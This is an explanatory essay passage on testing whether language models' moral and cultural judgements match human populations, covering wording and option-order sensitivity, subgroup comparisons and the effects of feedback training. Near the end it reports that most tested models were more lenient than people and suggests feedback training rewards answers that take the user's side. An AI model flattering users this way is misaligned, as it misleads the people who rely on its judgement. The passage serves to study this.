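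This kind of test is useful for a system that has to predict a community's judgements or, when asked, answer from that community's perspective. It shows little about how the model will advise a user who doesn't mention a country.

### How wording and format change the result

Before comparing a model with any population, researchers need to know whether it gives stable answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how a survey presents its questions could substantially alter which culture a model seemed to match. Agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict agreement on others, and models responded erratically when told to adopt a culture's perspective.

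Prompt format can have a large effect on a model's answers. When Dao-Sy and colleagues swapped options A and B in a test on the United States, Vietnam and Germany, about 28% of Phi-4's decisions changed. They averaged the two orders to remove this effect, but a researcher who used only one order would have recorded many preferences for a letter as preferences about people. In a separate test on five countries, Qwen2.5-7B's misalignment score ranged from 0.408 to 0.445 across three versions of the instructions. That difference is about two-fifths of the improvement the persona method achieved on the same model.

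Older models were also sensitive to wording. In 2022, Johnson asked Google's LaMDA model about the importance of family and got different answers depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant" (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). Johnson's benchmark therefore combines several paraphrases of each survey question. It also compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the population's, so a model that is certain where people are divided can't score well just by matching their average.

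A sound test would include at least the following checks.

| Check | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wordings | Ask each question in several paraphrases and report the range of scores | A difference between countries that is smaller than the effect of wording |
| Reversed order | Swap the options and count how many decisions change | A preference for the first option or for the letter A |
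| A way to decline | Offer equal treatment or refusal in half of the trials | A preference that exists only because the format demands one |
| Spread | Compare the distribution of answers in each dilemma, and include a coin toss as a baseline | False certainty, or a good score that comes from having no preferences |
| Groups within countries | Measure the distance to each group as well as to the national average | A model that matches one community and contradicts another |
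| The wrong country | Compare the model's answers for one country with other countries' preferences | A model that has become more like people in general |

The option to decline is important because people answer differently when they have it, as they did in Bigman and Gray's surveys. MultiTP's two-letter format doesn't include that option, so a model that would sensibly refuse to rank people by status has to record a preference anyway. Researchers should also report refusals as results, because discarding them limits the measurement to the questions the model answered.

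National averages can also conceal which group a model agrees with. Suppose a country consists of Communities A and B, and 55% of its people would spare the child over the older person. A model that always spares the child is 45 percentage points from the national average, but it always agrees with Community A and never with Community B. A model that spares the child 55% of the time matches the national average but neither community. Whether either model is acceptable depends on its purpose, and a developer who saw only the national score would not know that they had to choose between matching the average and matching one of the communities.

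The personas in Dao-Sy and colleagues' method are a poor substitute for data on real groups. The four American personas differ in only two of their ten attitudes, national pride and tolerance of contested moral acts. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) also found that a characteristic given to a model through a persona shifts its moral decisions more than the same characteristic shifts those of real people. A test of groups within a country therefore needs answers from members of those groups.

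### What training on human feedback changes

If a model resembles some populations more than others, the cause could be the text it first learned from or the later training on human feedback. Separating the two requires testing the same model before and after the feedback training. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using American opinion polls and models released by 2022. The models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than the earlier versions did.

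In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang found that a reward model called Starling gave higher scores to an assistant's statements that it was from English-speaking Western countries than to statements that it was from countries in the Middle East and Africa. A language model trained to maximise such scores could learn the same bias without anyone intending it. Starling dates from 2023, and newer reward models may behave differently.

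More recent evidence is less direct. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and others, who found that leading models, including Chinese ones, gave answers in Mandarin that were closer to those of Western populations than to those of the Chinese population. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese person reduced the gap only slightly. This fits the view that feedback training pulls models toward Western values, but the models may have acquired those values earlier in training, from text that is mostly English.

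Feedback training may also move models away from every population. Li and colleagues compared 13 models with human verdicts. Twelve were more lenient than the Reddit users, and all 13 were more lenient than the Chinese benchmark. On average, the models blamed the person telling the story in 40% of the Reddit disputes, compared with 54% for people. If raters prefer answers that take the user's side, feedback training would produce this pattern in any culture. Li and colleagues could not check this explanation because they did not test the models before feedback training. Reddit users may also be harsher than most people.

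Giving a model the same dilemmas before and after feedback training would show how much of each difference comes from the feedback. Training on pooled feedback can also make a model nearly certain of an answer that only a modest majority of people chose, so the comparison should cover the spread of answers as well as their average. Developers of many open-weight models publish the version that precedes this training, but companies with the leading commercial models usually do not, so outside researchers cannot run this test on the systems most people use.
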